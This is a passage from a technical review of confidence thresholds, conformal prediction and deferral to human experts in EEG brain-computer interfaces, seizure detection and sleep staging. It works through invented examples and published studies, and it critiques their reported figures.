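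Checking each group separately takes much more labelled data. Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted cases a developer needs to show, with 95% confidence, that selective error is below 10%. If the true error is 5%, 179 cases give an 80% chance of success for a single group. With fifty groups and one joint guarantee, each group needs 450. If the true error is 9%, each needs 13,407, because 9% is so close to the 10% limit. Similar sample-size requirements make it hard to bound the rate of missed seizures, because seizures are rare.

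*HSTTA* (2026), which matches EEG to the picture a person was looking at, warns that a confidence threshold tuned on other people may not transfer to a new user. It chooses the lowest threshold at which recordings from different sessions lead to sufficiently consistent answers about the same picture. This requires no labelled data from the new user, but a decoder can also be consistently wrong.

Equipment matters as well as people. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a change of machine type doubled the share of women whom the system would have recalled. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. A seizure detector in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol Using Gradient-Boosted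 Models for Zero-False-Alarm Seizure Detection* (2026) had a specificity of 1.000 (no false alarms) on children's recordings, but 0.83 to 0.98 on adults' recordings from another hospital. Staff would probably notice twice as many recalls or a run of false alarms, but they have much less evidence of a problem when errors rise and the number of referrals does not.

### A steady deferral rate with five times the errors

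In this invented example, a clinic tunes a threshold of 0.90 on 1,000 labelled EEG segments. Months later, it uses the same threshold on 1,000 new segments.

| | Tuning data | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the system | 700 | 720 |
| Errors among accepted segments | 35 | 180 |
| Selective error | 5% | 25% |
| Deferred to the clinician | 300 | 280 |
| Decoder's errors among deferred segments | 120 | 112 |

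The deferral rate has fallen from 30% to 28%, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The clinician has slightly less work and sees nothing wrong. Comparing the clinician's answers with the decoder's does not reveal the problem either, because the decoder is wrong on 40% of the deferred segments both times. In practice that share might rise and alert the clinician, but it does not have to. A new amplifier, for instance, could add noise that the decoder confidently mistakes for normal EEG, and those segments would never reach the clinician.

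The clinic can count the 180 errors only if someone who can recognise the right answer reviews the 720 accepted segments, because the only label on file for them is the decoder's own output. Hospitals have a similar difficulty evaluating other prediction models, because they observe outcomes only for patients selected by earlier clinical decisions. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this the selective labels problem and notes that it often occurs with distribution shift.

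Radiologists face the same prospect with software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that hospitals could no longer audit discrepancies between reports if no radiologist read those images. They suggest having radiologists report a random selection. In the invented clinic, rereading 50 randomly chosen accepted segments would reveal two or three errors at the old rate and twelve or thirteen at the new one. For motor imagery, rereading would not show what the user meant, but the clinic could occasionally ask the user to imagine moving a named hand and check whether the output matches.

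Small shifts take longer to detect. Priye and colleagues simulated a shift that changed the correct answers but left the inputs looking the same, so comparing old and new inputs could not reveal it. At 2.5% severity, their monitor detected the shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. At 5% severity, retuning the threshold on fresh labels restored accuracy to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the retuned system abstained on everything.

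### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that does not require calibrated probabilities. It outputs a set of possible labels, and a designer can let the system act when the set contains one label and defer when it contains more. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard recipe, which needs a trained model and n labelled cases that played no part in training it:

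1. Give each labelled case a score for how badly its true label fits, such as 1 minus the probability of that label.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the acceptable miss rate.
3. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 labelled trials and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A trial with probabilities of 0.60 for "left" and 0.40 for "right" gets both labels, so the system defers it. A trial with a probability of 0.95 for "left" gets only that label.

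The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, even if the decoder is badly overconfident, because the proof uses only the order of the scores. With 99 old scores, the new trial's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

This argument depends on the tuning cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 trials was equally likely. If the clinic tunes the decoder on Monday and the patient's EEG is different on Friday, the cases are no longer exchangeable. The sets may then contain the true label less than 90% of the time, and the clinic gets no warning from the method.

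Even when the assumption holds, a system with a 90% inclusion rate can be wrong on more than 10% of the cases it accepts. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 two-class trials get both labels, so their sets cannot be wrong. All 100 permitted misses can then fall among the other 500 trials, making the system wrong on 20% of the trials on which it acts. For this reason, Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish the overall risk from the average risk per accepted case. A deferral threshold needs to limit the probability of error among cases whose confidence exceeds it, the condition that *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets for selective classification.

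The guarantee is also an average over people. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on everyone else. Its sets can include the correct answer 90% of the time overall, yet miss it for every person the model has not seen. A guarantee for each possible input generally requires strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful. Zhou and colleagues' method trains a second model to predict where the original is likely to fail and enlarges the sets there, but someone still has to label a small sample from the new population to train it.

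### Why selection falls short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap between a system's accuracy on accepted cases and that of a perfect ranking is no larger than the sum of the causes they identified:

gap ≤ ambiguous inputs + limits of the model + ranking errors + sampling noise + practical problems

The sum is an upper limit and does not assign each error to a single cause. A larger model, for example, often improves both its predictions and their ranking.

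In the invented clinic, the decoder made 155 errors on the tuning data. A perfect ranking would have placed all of them among the 300 deferred segments, so the gap between the actual and ideal selective error was 5 percentage points. Months later, the decoder makes 292 errors. A perfect ranking would defer 280 of them to the clinician and accept 12, for a selective error of 1.7%. The actual selective error is 25%, a gap of about 23 points. The decoder has become less accurate, but most of the harm comes from errors with confidence above the threshold.

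Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of shift on everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions, and on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Accuracy on the accepted images fell further below the ideal as the photographs became more distorted and when the images came from the new hospital system. The researchers conclude that abstention no longer picked out the easy cases and that the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". They recommend combining a threshold with a more robust ranking or a check for shift. A check of the inputs alone would still miss the kind of change that Priye and colleagues simulated, in which the right answers change while the inputs stay the same.

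## Rejecting uncertain trials in recorded brain-computer interface data

Researchers usually test abstention in brain-computer interfaces on existing recordings. They train a decoder on some of the trials, run it on the others, drop the trials with the lowest confidence and compute the accuracy on the rest. The people in the recordings followed cues, so the correct answer is known for every trial, and researchers can try any number of thresholds on the same recording. In a review of 53 papers on uncertainty in EEG, heart, muscle and similar signals, de Jong and colleagues found that 34% rejected difficult test cases, which made rejection the most common use of an uncertainty estimate. De Jong and colleagues recommend reporting a range of thresholds, because nobody has established the right balance between accuracy and coverage and two decoders can't be compared fairly at a single threshold.

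### Six decoders on four datasets

Suurmeijer and colleagues compared six decoders on four public motor imagery datasets. They trained each decoder on 80% of a person's trials and tested it on that person's remaining 20%.

- CSP-LDA is the combination of common spatial patterns and linear discriminant analysis described earlier.
- MDRM (minimum distance to Riemannian mean) represents each trial by a table of how strongly every pair of electrodes varies together. It averages these tables for each imagined movement and assigns a new trial to the nearest average. Such tables lie on a curved surface, so the method measures distance along that surface.
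- MDRM-T is MDRM with temperature scaling.
- The convolutional neural network (CNN) learns its own filters from the EEG.
- The deep ensemble averages five such networks, which start training from different random values.
- DUQ is a network that learns a reference point for each class and bases its confidence on how close a trial lies to these points.

The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last column is the net calibration error, which sums the same gaps between accuracy and confidence as the ECE but keeps their signs, so it is negative for an overconfident decoder.

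| Decoder | Accuracy | ECE | Net calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRM | 68% | 0.17 | +0.11 (underconfident) |
| MDRM-T | 68% | 0.13 | −0.03 (slightly overconfident) |
| CSP-LDA | 73% | 0.14 | −0.05 (slightly overconfident) |
| DUQ | 65% | 0.23 | −0.19 (overconfident) |
| Deep ensemble | 76% | 0.24 | −0.17 (overconfident) |
| Single CNN | 76% | 0.18 | −0.06 (overconfident) |

The single CNN and the ensemble were the most accurate, but the ensemble's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17 percentage points. If that gap were the same at every confidence level, outputs given with 90% confidence would be right 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the probabilities from deep networks are not reliable enough for a rejection system, while those from CSP-LDA and MDRM-T are fairly reliable.

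That conclusion fits DUQ and the ensemble better than the single CNN, which was barely more overconfident than CSP-LDA. On one dataset, CSP-LDA had a larger ECE than the CNN (0.23 against 0.21). Calibration also varied considerably between people. On the BCI Competition IV 2a dataset, the CNN's net error averaged −0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.117 between people, so it must have been clearly overconfident for some of them and underconfident for others.

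The ECE values probably overstate how miscalibrated the decoders are. The 2a dataset has 576 trials per person. If the researchers used all of them, a fifth is about 115 trials, or roughly a dozen in each confidence bin. Accuracy in a bin that small can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated decoder would show an ECE of nearly 0.1. Chance affects the net error less because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the direction of the miscalibration is more certain than its size.

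### What rejection gains and costs

Rejecting the least confident trials raised accuracy for every decoder on every dataset. On dataset 2a, which has four imagined movements, rejecting 70% of the trials raised the MDRM-T decoder's accuracy from under 60% to over 80%.

Out of 100 trials, MDRM-T would get about 58 right and 42 wrong if it acted on all of them. With the threshold, it acts on 30 and gets about 24 right and 6 wrong. Withholding output on the other 70 avoids 36 mistakes but loses 34 correct commands. Under Chow's rule, the threshold is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least about twice as bad as a withheld output.

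A more accurate decoder can be an alternative to a rejection threshold. The CNN classified 72% of trials in the same dataset correctly without rejecting any, so it made 28 mistakes per 100 trials. MDRM-T with its threshold is better than the CNN only if a mistake is more than about three times as bad as a withheld output.

The CNN also gave the best combination of high accuracy and few rejections. Its probabilities were too high, but its ranking of the trials was still useful. A designer who wants the CNN's accuracy can set the cut-off by counting errors on held-out trials from the same person, instead of assuming that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being correct. Computing time is not an obstacle, since even the ensemble needed about six milliseconds per trial on a laptop.

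### Rejection for new users

A decoder has no trials from a new user to learn from. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Cross-Subject Motor Imagery Classification*, Manivannan, de Jong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on eight of the nine people in the 2a dataset and tested them on the ninth, repeating this for every person. They also tested the networks on trials held back from the eight. Accuracy was 67–73% on the familiar people and 54–59% on the new ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

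The uncertainty estimates also got worse. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right output, the wrong output should be more uncertain. For an ordinary network, this was true of 76% of pairs for familiar people but only 67% for new people (50% would be chance). The decoder therefore makes more errors for a new user, and the uncertainty threshold is worse at finding them.

Some methods are meant to help in this situation by estimating the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In an ensemble, disagreement between the networks is taken as a sign of such gaps. Manivannan and colleagues tested five of these methods, and none was clearly better than the plain softmax probability at spotting errors on new people. An ensemble of ten networks had the best accuracy, but its total uncertainty ranked the errors no better than a single network's did, and the disagreement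 alone ranked them slightly worse (64% of pairs ranked correctly). The researchers could not tell whether noise in the EEG matters more than gaps in the model or whether these methods fail to measure the gaps.

### Spoken commands

Kim and Ko tested a larger set of commands. Healthy adults spoke 12 words or phrases aloud, including "help me", "pain" and "stop", and the decoder used scalp EEG to distinguish these from one another and from a resting state. An ensemble of 32 small networks was right on 70.9% of all trials and on 87.0% of the more confident half. When it answered only the most confident 70% of trials, 19% of its answers were wrong. Keeping that error rate at or below 15% limited it to answering about 52% of trials.

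These figures are more believable because the researchers kept each block of four consecutive trials together when they split the data into training and test sets. Trials recorded close together resemble each other, so a decoder can look better than it is if it is trained on one trial and tested on its neighbour.

The system didn't reject any one command much more often than the others. At 50% coverage, it accepted between 45% and 56% of the trials for most words. If every attempt had the same chance of being accepted, someone saying "help me" would need about two attempts on average. The actual number is probably higher, because a loose electrode or an unusual pronunciation would affect repeated attempts.

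The result's meaning for people who cannot speak is less clear. The jaw and tongue muscles used in speaking add artefacts to the EEG. The researchers reduced these artefacts, but any that remained may have helped the decoder. The paper also reports about 1,300 trials per person but not how many people took part.

In this experiment, larger ensembles were better calibrated. The ECE was 2.6% with 32 networks, compared with 6.8% for EEGNet, a widely used small network for EEG. Suurmeijer and colleagues found the opposite, possibly because they left their ensemble uncorrected, whereas Kim and Ko fitted a temperature to each network on separate trials.

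### Language models that settle uncertain words

Systems that decode whole sentences often combine the brain signal with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* (2025) examines a design in which the language model compensates when the neural decoder is uncertain, so doubtful output goes to a second program rather than to a person. The decoder's confidence did not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. When the researchers used the known answers to alter the probabilities without changing the decoder's most likely text, performance improved substantially. A working system would not have those answers, so the experiment measures the benefit of better confidence estimates but does not show how to produce them.

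In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Huang, Narasimha and colleagues (2026) traced the overconfidence to the usual training method, which relies on extreme probabilities to work out when each sound occurs. When they separated the timing from the classification, confidence became more reliable with no loss of accuracy.

This work does not apply directly to EEG, because the recordings very probably came from electrodes inside the skull. *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the follow-up's decoders as invasive, and a related conference poster, *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* (2025), analysed recordings from electrodes implanted in the brain.

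Zhang and Liu also found that context can make the remaining errors harder to detect. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to identify which of 1,464 snippets of speech a person was hearing. Adding evidence from the preceding moments raised accuracy from 44% to 59%. Their confidence score was the difference between the top two snippets' scores after this step.

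For trials that the decoder had first got wrong, whether a large gap indicated a successful correction depended on the right snippet's original rank. If the right snippet had ranked second or third, context corrected 84% of the trials with the largest gaps and 42% of those with the smallest. If it had ranked between 21st and 50th, the figures were 0.6% and 1.4%, so trials with larger gaps were corrected less often. Context can push one wrong snippet far ahead of another while the right one is still well behind. In one case, the right snippet climbed from 40th to 7th place while confidence in a wrong answer rose sharply. Trials in which the right snippet had originally ranked below 20th made up 47% of the remaining errors.

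Recalibration cannot correct this misleading order. The researchers instead kept the brain-signal scores separate from the context scores and used both to estimate confidence. This increased the share of MEG segments the system could answer from 56.7% to 74.5%, with the same inclusion rate of 92%. Each answer was a list of about five candidates, so a person or another system would still have to choose among them.

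### A reported safety rate of 94–97%

*Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) presents GUARDIAN, a monitor that checks each decoded command before a robot carries it out. The researchers tested it on the stored 2a recordings. Imagined movements of the left hand, right hand, feet and tongue stood for the commands grasp, release, move and rotate.

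The monitor halts the robot if the probabilities are spread too evenly over the four commands, if the signal has too much power at frequencies typical of muscle noise, or if the decoded command has changed too often in the last tenth of a second. It also checks that the target is within reach and that the planned movement is valid. The reported safety rate was 94–97%, although the decoders were right only 27–46% of the time.

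"Safety" here means the share of trials on which the monitor stops a wrong command or allows a correct one. Stopping a correct command counts against the monitor as much as allowing a wrong one, so a monitor that stopped everything would score 100% minus the decoder's accuracy, which is the third column below.

| Decoder | Accuracy | Safety if every command is stopped | Safety with confidence alone | Safety with all checks | Commands stopped with all checks |
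|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 54% | 78.2% | 94.2% | 52.3% |
| Riemannian | 30% | 70% | 71.4% | 95.8% | 68.1% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 72% | 73.8% | 96.3% | 70.4% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 73% | 74.2% | 97.0% | 71.2% |

Blocking most commands could not by itself produce scores of 94–97%. It could nearly produce the scores for confidence alone, which were only one or two points higher than blocking every command for three of the four decoders. The full set of checks scored 16 to 24 points higher than confidence alone. Removing the check on how evenly the probabilities are spread lowered scores by 7 to 12 points, and removing the check for muscle noise lowered them by 2 to 4.

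A high safety rate under this definition still allows some unwanted movements. The reported figures imply that 8–10% of the commands that reached the robot would have been wrong.

There are also strong reasons to doubt the figures. The RealIntent decoder was right on 27% of trials, when guessing gives 25%. For its safety rate to be 97%, the monitor would have to allow about 26 of the 27 correct commands in every 100 trials and stop all but two or three of the 73 wrong ones. It seems unlikely to have enough information to do this, because it relies mainly on the decoders' own probabilities, which are a poor guide to correctness. The Riemannian decoder was right 35% of the time when it was about 94% confident and 34% of the time when it was about 35% confident.

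The published settings contradict the results as well. The monitor averages the Riemannian decoder's output with an equal 25% for each command, then checks how evenly the resulting probabilities are spread. Even if the decoder put 100% on one command, the average would be 62.5% for that command and 12.5% for each of the other three. On the monitor's scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread), that is 0.77, which exceeds the limit of 0.75. With these settings the monitor would stop every command from this decoder, but the paper reports that it stopped 68.1%.

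Other figures are inconsistent. When the researchers varied the confidence threshold, the best safety rates were 57–70%, but their comparison of the checks gives 71–78% for confidence alone. Their noise experiment starts from a safety rate of 36.5% on clean signals, far below the headline result. Until someone reproduces the 94–97%, it is not good evidence that extra checks can make a near-random decoder safe.

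### Showing the user that the signal is unclear

*OmniNeuro* (Aghaei Nia, 2026) proposes a feedback system for stroke rehabilitation that displays the reason for withholding a command, so the user does not have to guess what went wrong. If the estimated probability of a movement is between 0.4 and 0.6, or if the recording contains strong artefacts, the sound fades out, the screen shows "Signal Unclear" and the user gets an instruction to relax and try again. The aim is to avoid rewarding the wrong brain activity.

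With two possible outputs, this band is the same as a confidence threshold of 0.60. By Chow's rule, that threshold is appropriate if a mistake is two and a half times as bad as a withheld output. It seems lenient for a system meant to avoid misleading feedback.

The evaluation did not test the rule. On stored recordings from 109 people, the decoder reached 58.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for CSP-LDA. If its probabilities were calibrated, its average confidence would also be 58.5%, which is inside the band the rule rejects, so the rule might reject a large share of trials. Aghaei Nia does not report how many trials fell in the band or how accurate the rest were. In a separate analysis with simulated users, variation between trials was 14% lower with explanatory feedback.

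Three people tried the system for half an hour each. One, who usually got poor results with BCIs, described a message about muscle noise that advised relaxing the jaw. The music started once this person stopped clenching their teeth. An explanation can evidently help someone fix a bad recording, but three interviews are too few to establish how often it does. The system also gave that message because it detected an artefact, not because a probability fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

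### After a trial is dropped

In a replay study, no clinician, caregiver or user decides the rejected trials, and accuracy is calculated only on the accepted ones. These experiments therefore cannot measure the human error rate, and the value of deferral depends on that rate. De Jong and colleagues urge designers to work out what will happen to the people whose cases a classifier rejects. Manivannan and colleagues note that a BCI typically sends no command when it rejects a trial.

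The evidence also comes from fewer people than one might expect from the number of studies. The same nine volunteers supplied all the data for the test on new users and for GUARDIAN, as well as one of the four datasets in the comparison of six decoders. Working with recorded data also allows processing that would delay a live system. Suurmeijer and colleagues, for example, filtered the EEG with a method that uses samples from both before and after each moment.

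In motor imagery, the obvious response to a rejected trial is for the user to try again, but a recording doesn't include that second attempt. At 30% coverage, as in the MDRM-T example, a user would need an average of 3.3 attempts per command if each attempt had the same independent chance of being accepted. A real user might concentrate harder after getting no response, get tired, or start imagining the movement differently, and each of these would change the EEG that the decoder receives. Suurmeijer and colleagues propose live experiments to test whether withholding doubtful feedback helps people learn motor imagery, and whether users feel more in control of a device that responds less often but more accurately.

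## Recorded clinical cases with a simulated expert

Patient recordings allow a fuller test than motor imagery trials because they often come with an expert's reading. Researchers can replay a recording, let the system choose which parts to defer, and fill in the expert's recorded or simulated answer for those parts. This gives a combined error rate for the software and the expert, but the rate is only as realistic as the answers used in place of a live expert's.

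### Finding seizures in 220 days of EEG

Becker and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on recordings from 54 people with epilepsy, 42 of whom had seizures while being recorded. Each person wore four electrodes behind the ears, alongside a standard scalp EEG, for about four days on average. The roughly 220 days of EEG contained 114 seizures. People tolerate electrodes behind the ears better than a full cap, so patients could one day use them to record at home for weeks. Doctors need reliable seizure counts to judge whether a drug is working, but patients often under-report their seizures.

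The detector uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds a boundary between two classes, to label overlapping two-second pieces of EEG. It flags a seizure when it labels more than 7 of 10 successive pieces "seizure". The researchers trained one version on a clear ten-second stretch of each seizure and another on whole seizures.

They also tried two confidence measures. One is a piece's distance from the SVM's boundary. The other, called a trust score, is the piece's distance to the nearest labelled example of the other class divided by its distance to the nearest labelled example of the predicted class. If a piece labelled "no seizure" is 4 units from the nearest seizure example and 2 units from the nearest seizure-free one, its trust score is 2. A score below 1 means that the nearest example belongs to the class the SVM didn't predict.

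The deferral rule has four steps:

1. Place each seizure flag in the middle of a five-minute segment, and merge such segments if they are less than five minutes apart.
2. Cut the rest of the recording into five-minute segments.
3. Score each of these by the average confidence of its least confident 5% of pieces, which is about 15 out of 300.
4. Defer every flagged segment, then add the least confident of the others until the deferred segments make up the chosen share of the recording.

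Averaging over all the pieces in a segment worked worst, probably because a half-minute seizure hardly changes a five-minute average. A seizure counted as found if at least ten seconds of it fell in a deferred segment.

| | Trained on clear ten-second stretches | Trained on whole seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures found without a reader | 64% | 83% |
| False alarms per 24 hours without a reader | 2.9 | 17.2 |
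| Share of EEG in flagged segments | 1% | 4.5% |
| Share deferred to find about 90% of seizures | 11% | 9% |
| Share deferred to find 99% | 36% | 38% |
| Share deferred to find all | 50% | 62% |

Using confidence to choose what the reader checked raised the first detector's sensitivity (the share of seizures found) from 64% to 89%. Checking a random tenth of the unflagged EEG, a similar amount of reading, would have raised it only to about 68%, because the reader would have found about a tenth of the missed seizures. Without a reader, the two detectors' sensitivities differed by 19 percentage points, but they needed nearly the same amount of deferral to reach 90% or 99%.

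The two confidence measures ranked the pieces of EEG very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.2 (1 means the same order). They were about equally good at finding missed seizures, but trust scores were much better at finding false alarms. Removing the least trusted pieces before the 7-out-of-10 vote cut the first detector's false alarms from 2.9 to 1.7 a day and barely changed its sensitivity. Removing pieces by their distance from the boundary instead raised false alarms to 5.4 a day.

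### Hours of review

A neurologist typically needs one to two hours to read 24 hours of EEG. If reading time falls in proportion to the amount of EEG, the deferred shares translate as follows:

| Share deferred | EEG to review per 24 hours | Reading time | Seizures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 6–12 minutes | About 90% |
| 40% | 9.6 hours | 24–48 minutes | About 99% |
| 50% | 12 hours | 30–60 minutes | All, with the first detector |
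| 62% | 14.9 hours | 37–74 minutes | All, with the second detector |

As with sleep scoring, the actual saving would probably be smaller. At 40% deferral, each day of EEG leaves the reader about 40 separate stretches, averaging 15 minutes, and the reader has to work out the context of each one. These are also the stretches where the software's confidence was lowest, so they may take longer to read than ordinary EEG.

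Becker and colleagues estimate that the method would be practical in a clinic if it reached perfect sensitivity with only 5–10% of the data deferred, but it needed at least five times as much. The 50% and 62% figures are also imprecise, because the increase in sensitivity from 99% to 100% depended on a single seizure. The researchers found these shares by trying many values on the same recordings, so a clinic that fixed the share at 50% in advance might not find every seizure in new patients. Even if a method missed none of 114 seizures with a share fixed in advance, its true miss rate could be nearly 3%.

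The rule needs the whole recording for its ranking, so it cannot be used directly as a bedside alarm. Each flagged segment also includes two and a half minutes of EEG after the flag, which a live system would have to wait for. This experiment does not show how many seizures a live version would find.

### The perfect reader

Becker and colleagues' results depend heavily on their assumption that the reader labels every deferred segment correctly. Since every flagged segment goes to the reader, the system's sensitivity is the share of seizures in deferred segments multiplied by the reader's sensitivity. If the reader recognises 90% of the seizures in those segments, the system finds 81% of seizures at 10% deferral and at most 90% at any deferral level. Assuming a perfect reader also guarantees zero false alarms, since that reader rejects every false flag.

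The way the researchers selected seizures made it more plausible that an expert would read the signal perfectly than it would be in practice. A neurologist first marked all seizures using video and the standard scalp EEG, then looked for them in the behind-the-ear signal alone. The researchers included only the 63% that the neurologist could recognise there, and so excluded the seizures a human reader would have missed.

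If the 114 included seizures were 63% of the total, there were about 180. Detecting every included seizure would then give a sensitivity of 63% for all seizures, and the 90% figure would become about 57%. These conversions are rough because the study averaged sensitivity over patients. But deferring more of the same signal to an expert cannot recover seizures that the expert cannot see in it. Detecting those seizures would take more electrodes or another kind of sensor.

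### Deferring half of a night's sleep

The assumption of a perfect reader suits sleep staging less well because experts often disagree about the right answer. A scorer labels each 30-second epoch of the night as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, or one of three non-REM stages, from N1 (lightest) to N3 (deepest). Two scorers agree on about 83% of epochs and have particular difficulty with N1.

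In *COVER*, Song, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried to let software keep as many epochs as possible while misclassifying no more than 5% of them. They used 39 recordings from 20 people, containing 42,308 epochs. The main classifier takes one EEG channel and one epoch at a time, and was right on 76% of all epochs.

COVER keeps the classifier's labels but replaces its confidence score. A second model labels the same epoch from 35 hand-designed measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. A simple formula then estimates the chance that the main classifier is wrong from both models' probabilities and how the models disagree. Two epochs with the same top probability can get different scores if the second model agrees with the label on only one of them. A final step adjusts the formula to accept as many epochs as possible within the 5% limit, rather than to predict errors equally well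 everywhere.

For each test person, the researchers developed the score on 15 other people and set the cut-off on four more. Plain confidence accepted an average of 31.5% of a person's epochs with an error rate of 3.9%, while COVER accepted 50.4% with an error rate of 4.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from learning to predict errors. When the two methods each accepted 20,639 epochs, the learned score, before its final adjustment, let through 867 errors, compared with 1,467 for plain confidence.

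These results are promising but preliminary. Song and colleagues added the final adjustment after a planned series of tests did not meet its success criterion, and they evaluated it on the same 20 people. Four people are also too few to guarantee an error rate for the next person.

The error rate was much higher for light sleep (N1) than overall. COVER accepted 288 epochs that were really N1, and the classifier had mislabelled 269 of them. For REM sleep, 15% of the accepted epochs had the wrong label, compared with under 1% for wakefulness.

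Song and colleagues plan to send the deferred epochs to a larger model, which they have not built, and they did not test human review. Their published counts still show how much the total number of errors would depend on who or what reads the deferred epochs. The main classifier was wrong on about 44% of them. The table gives the total for each of three hypothetical readers by adding that reader's mistakes to the 982 errors among the accepted epochs.

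| Who decides the deferred epochs | Errors among all 42,308 epochs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The main classifier | 10,149 | 24% |
| A perfect reader | 982 | 2% |
| A reader who is wrong on 17% of them | About 4,500 | 11% |
| A reader who is wrong on 30% of them | About 7,200 | 17% |

The last row may be closer to reality than the second, because deferred epochs tend to be difficult for people too. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, most of the substantial disagreements between human scorers fell in the parts of the night that the software marked as uncertain. Even if a reviewer considers such an epoch carefully, a second expert may well choose another sleep stage.

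*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* measured how human review changed the agreement between automatic scores and two experts. Before review, the automatic scores matched each expert on 79.6% of epochs. After a thorough review, agreement rose to 82.2% with one expert and fell to 78.4% with the other. The review made little or no difference on epochs where the two experts had agreed. The reviewers had mostly moved doubtful epochs towards one expert's way of scoring, so whether the review appeared to help depended on which expert's labels were used as the reference.

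A reviewer who sees more data than the software can have an advantage over it. In *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, a sleep technologist reviewed the uncertain epochs of 20 nights. The software had used a single channel, but the technologist could look at all of them, including airflow and blood oxygen, and at the minutes before and after each epoch. A simulation that only replaces wrong labels with right ones cannot separate the benefit of this extra information from the benefit of human judgement.

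### Withholding treatment when the signal is poor

Some implanted devices treat epilepsy by stimulating the brain when they detect abnormal activity. A noisy recording could trigger such a device unnecessarily. In *CLSP-REQA*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a system that predicts seizures up to 30 minutes ahead and becomes more cautious as the signal gets worse.

Every ten seconds, one network estimates the probability p that a seizure is coming, and another gives the signal a quality score q from 0 to 1. The system combines them into a confidence score c:

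- If q is above 0.8, c = p.
- If q is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.8, c = p · q^1.5.
- If q is 0.5 or lower, c is the smaller of p · q and 0.3, and the system raises a warning about signal quality.

The system recommends immediate intervention if the confidence score is 0.8 or more, issues an alert if it is from 0.6 up to 0.8, and continues to monitor if it is below 0.6. With p = 0.9, it would recommend intervention at a signal quality of 0.9. At a quality of 0.75, the score would be 0.58 and the system would only monitor. The system abstains on uncertain cases without sending them to a clinician, and it gives a warning on the worst signals.

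The score c is not the probability that the system is correct. A clean signal with p = 0.05 gives c = 0.05, even though the prediction of no seizure is then quite certain. A noisy signal with p = 0.95 can also give a low c. Both cases lead to "monitor", but only the second might need someone to check the electrodes or the patient. A designer who wanted to add a clinician would therefore have to use p and q separately to decide when to defer.

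Chen and colleagues tested the system on stored scalp recordings from 23 children and young people (198 seizures) and 14 adults (47 seizures), using different patients for training and testing. When given one window from before a seizure and one from a seizure-free period, the system scored the pre-seizure window higher 74% of the time in the younger group and 70% in the adults. With a cut-off of c = 0.5 in the younger group, it correctly identified 69% of pre-seizure windows and 65% of seizure-free ones. Misclassifying the other 35% of seizure-free windows would produce about 126 false positives an hour, although many would merge into a single alarm. The researchers do not give error rates at 0.6 and 0.8, the levels at which the system would act.

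In the tenth of windows with the worst signal quality, the cap prevents confidence from exceeding 0.3. The highest confidence in these windows was 0.995 before any correction and still 0.943 after temperature scaling. The capped system's average calibration was about as good as that of the standard methods, with an ECE of 0.052, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling and 0.046 for a more flexible correction that also used q.

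That protection can also block treatment before a real seizure. In the researchers' example patient, signal quality stayed at about 0.5 before the seizure. Their formula limits c to 0.3 at a quality of 0.5 and to about 0.35 just above it. Both limits are well below the level for even an alert, so sustained high predictions could not trigger the intervention signal, although the researchers write that they could.

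The quality score, q, fell when the researchers added artificial noise. It correlated with an independent measure of signal quality (0.67) but hardly at all with p (0.04). It is unclear how the network learned to score quality, because the training loss applied only to p, which does not depend on q. Chen and colleagues call the study a feasibility demonstration and see a trial with new patients at several hospitals as the next step.

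### Using clinicians' past opinions

A simulation can use clinicians' actual mistakes instead of assuming that they make none. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) did this with mammograms and chest X-rays in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Their system, CoDoC, is an add-on to an existing diagnostic program. For each past case, it needs the program's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis (from a biopsy, for example), but not the images.

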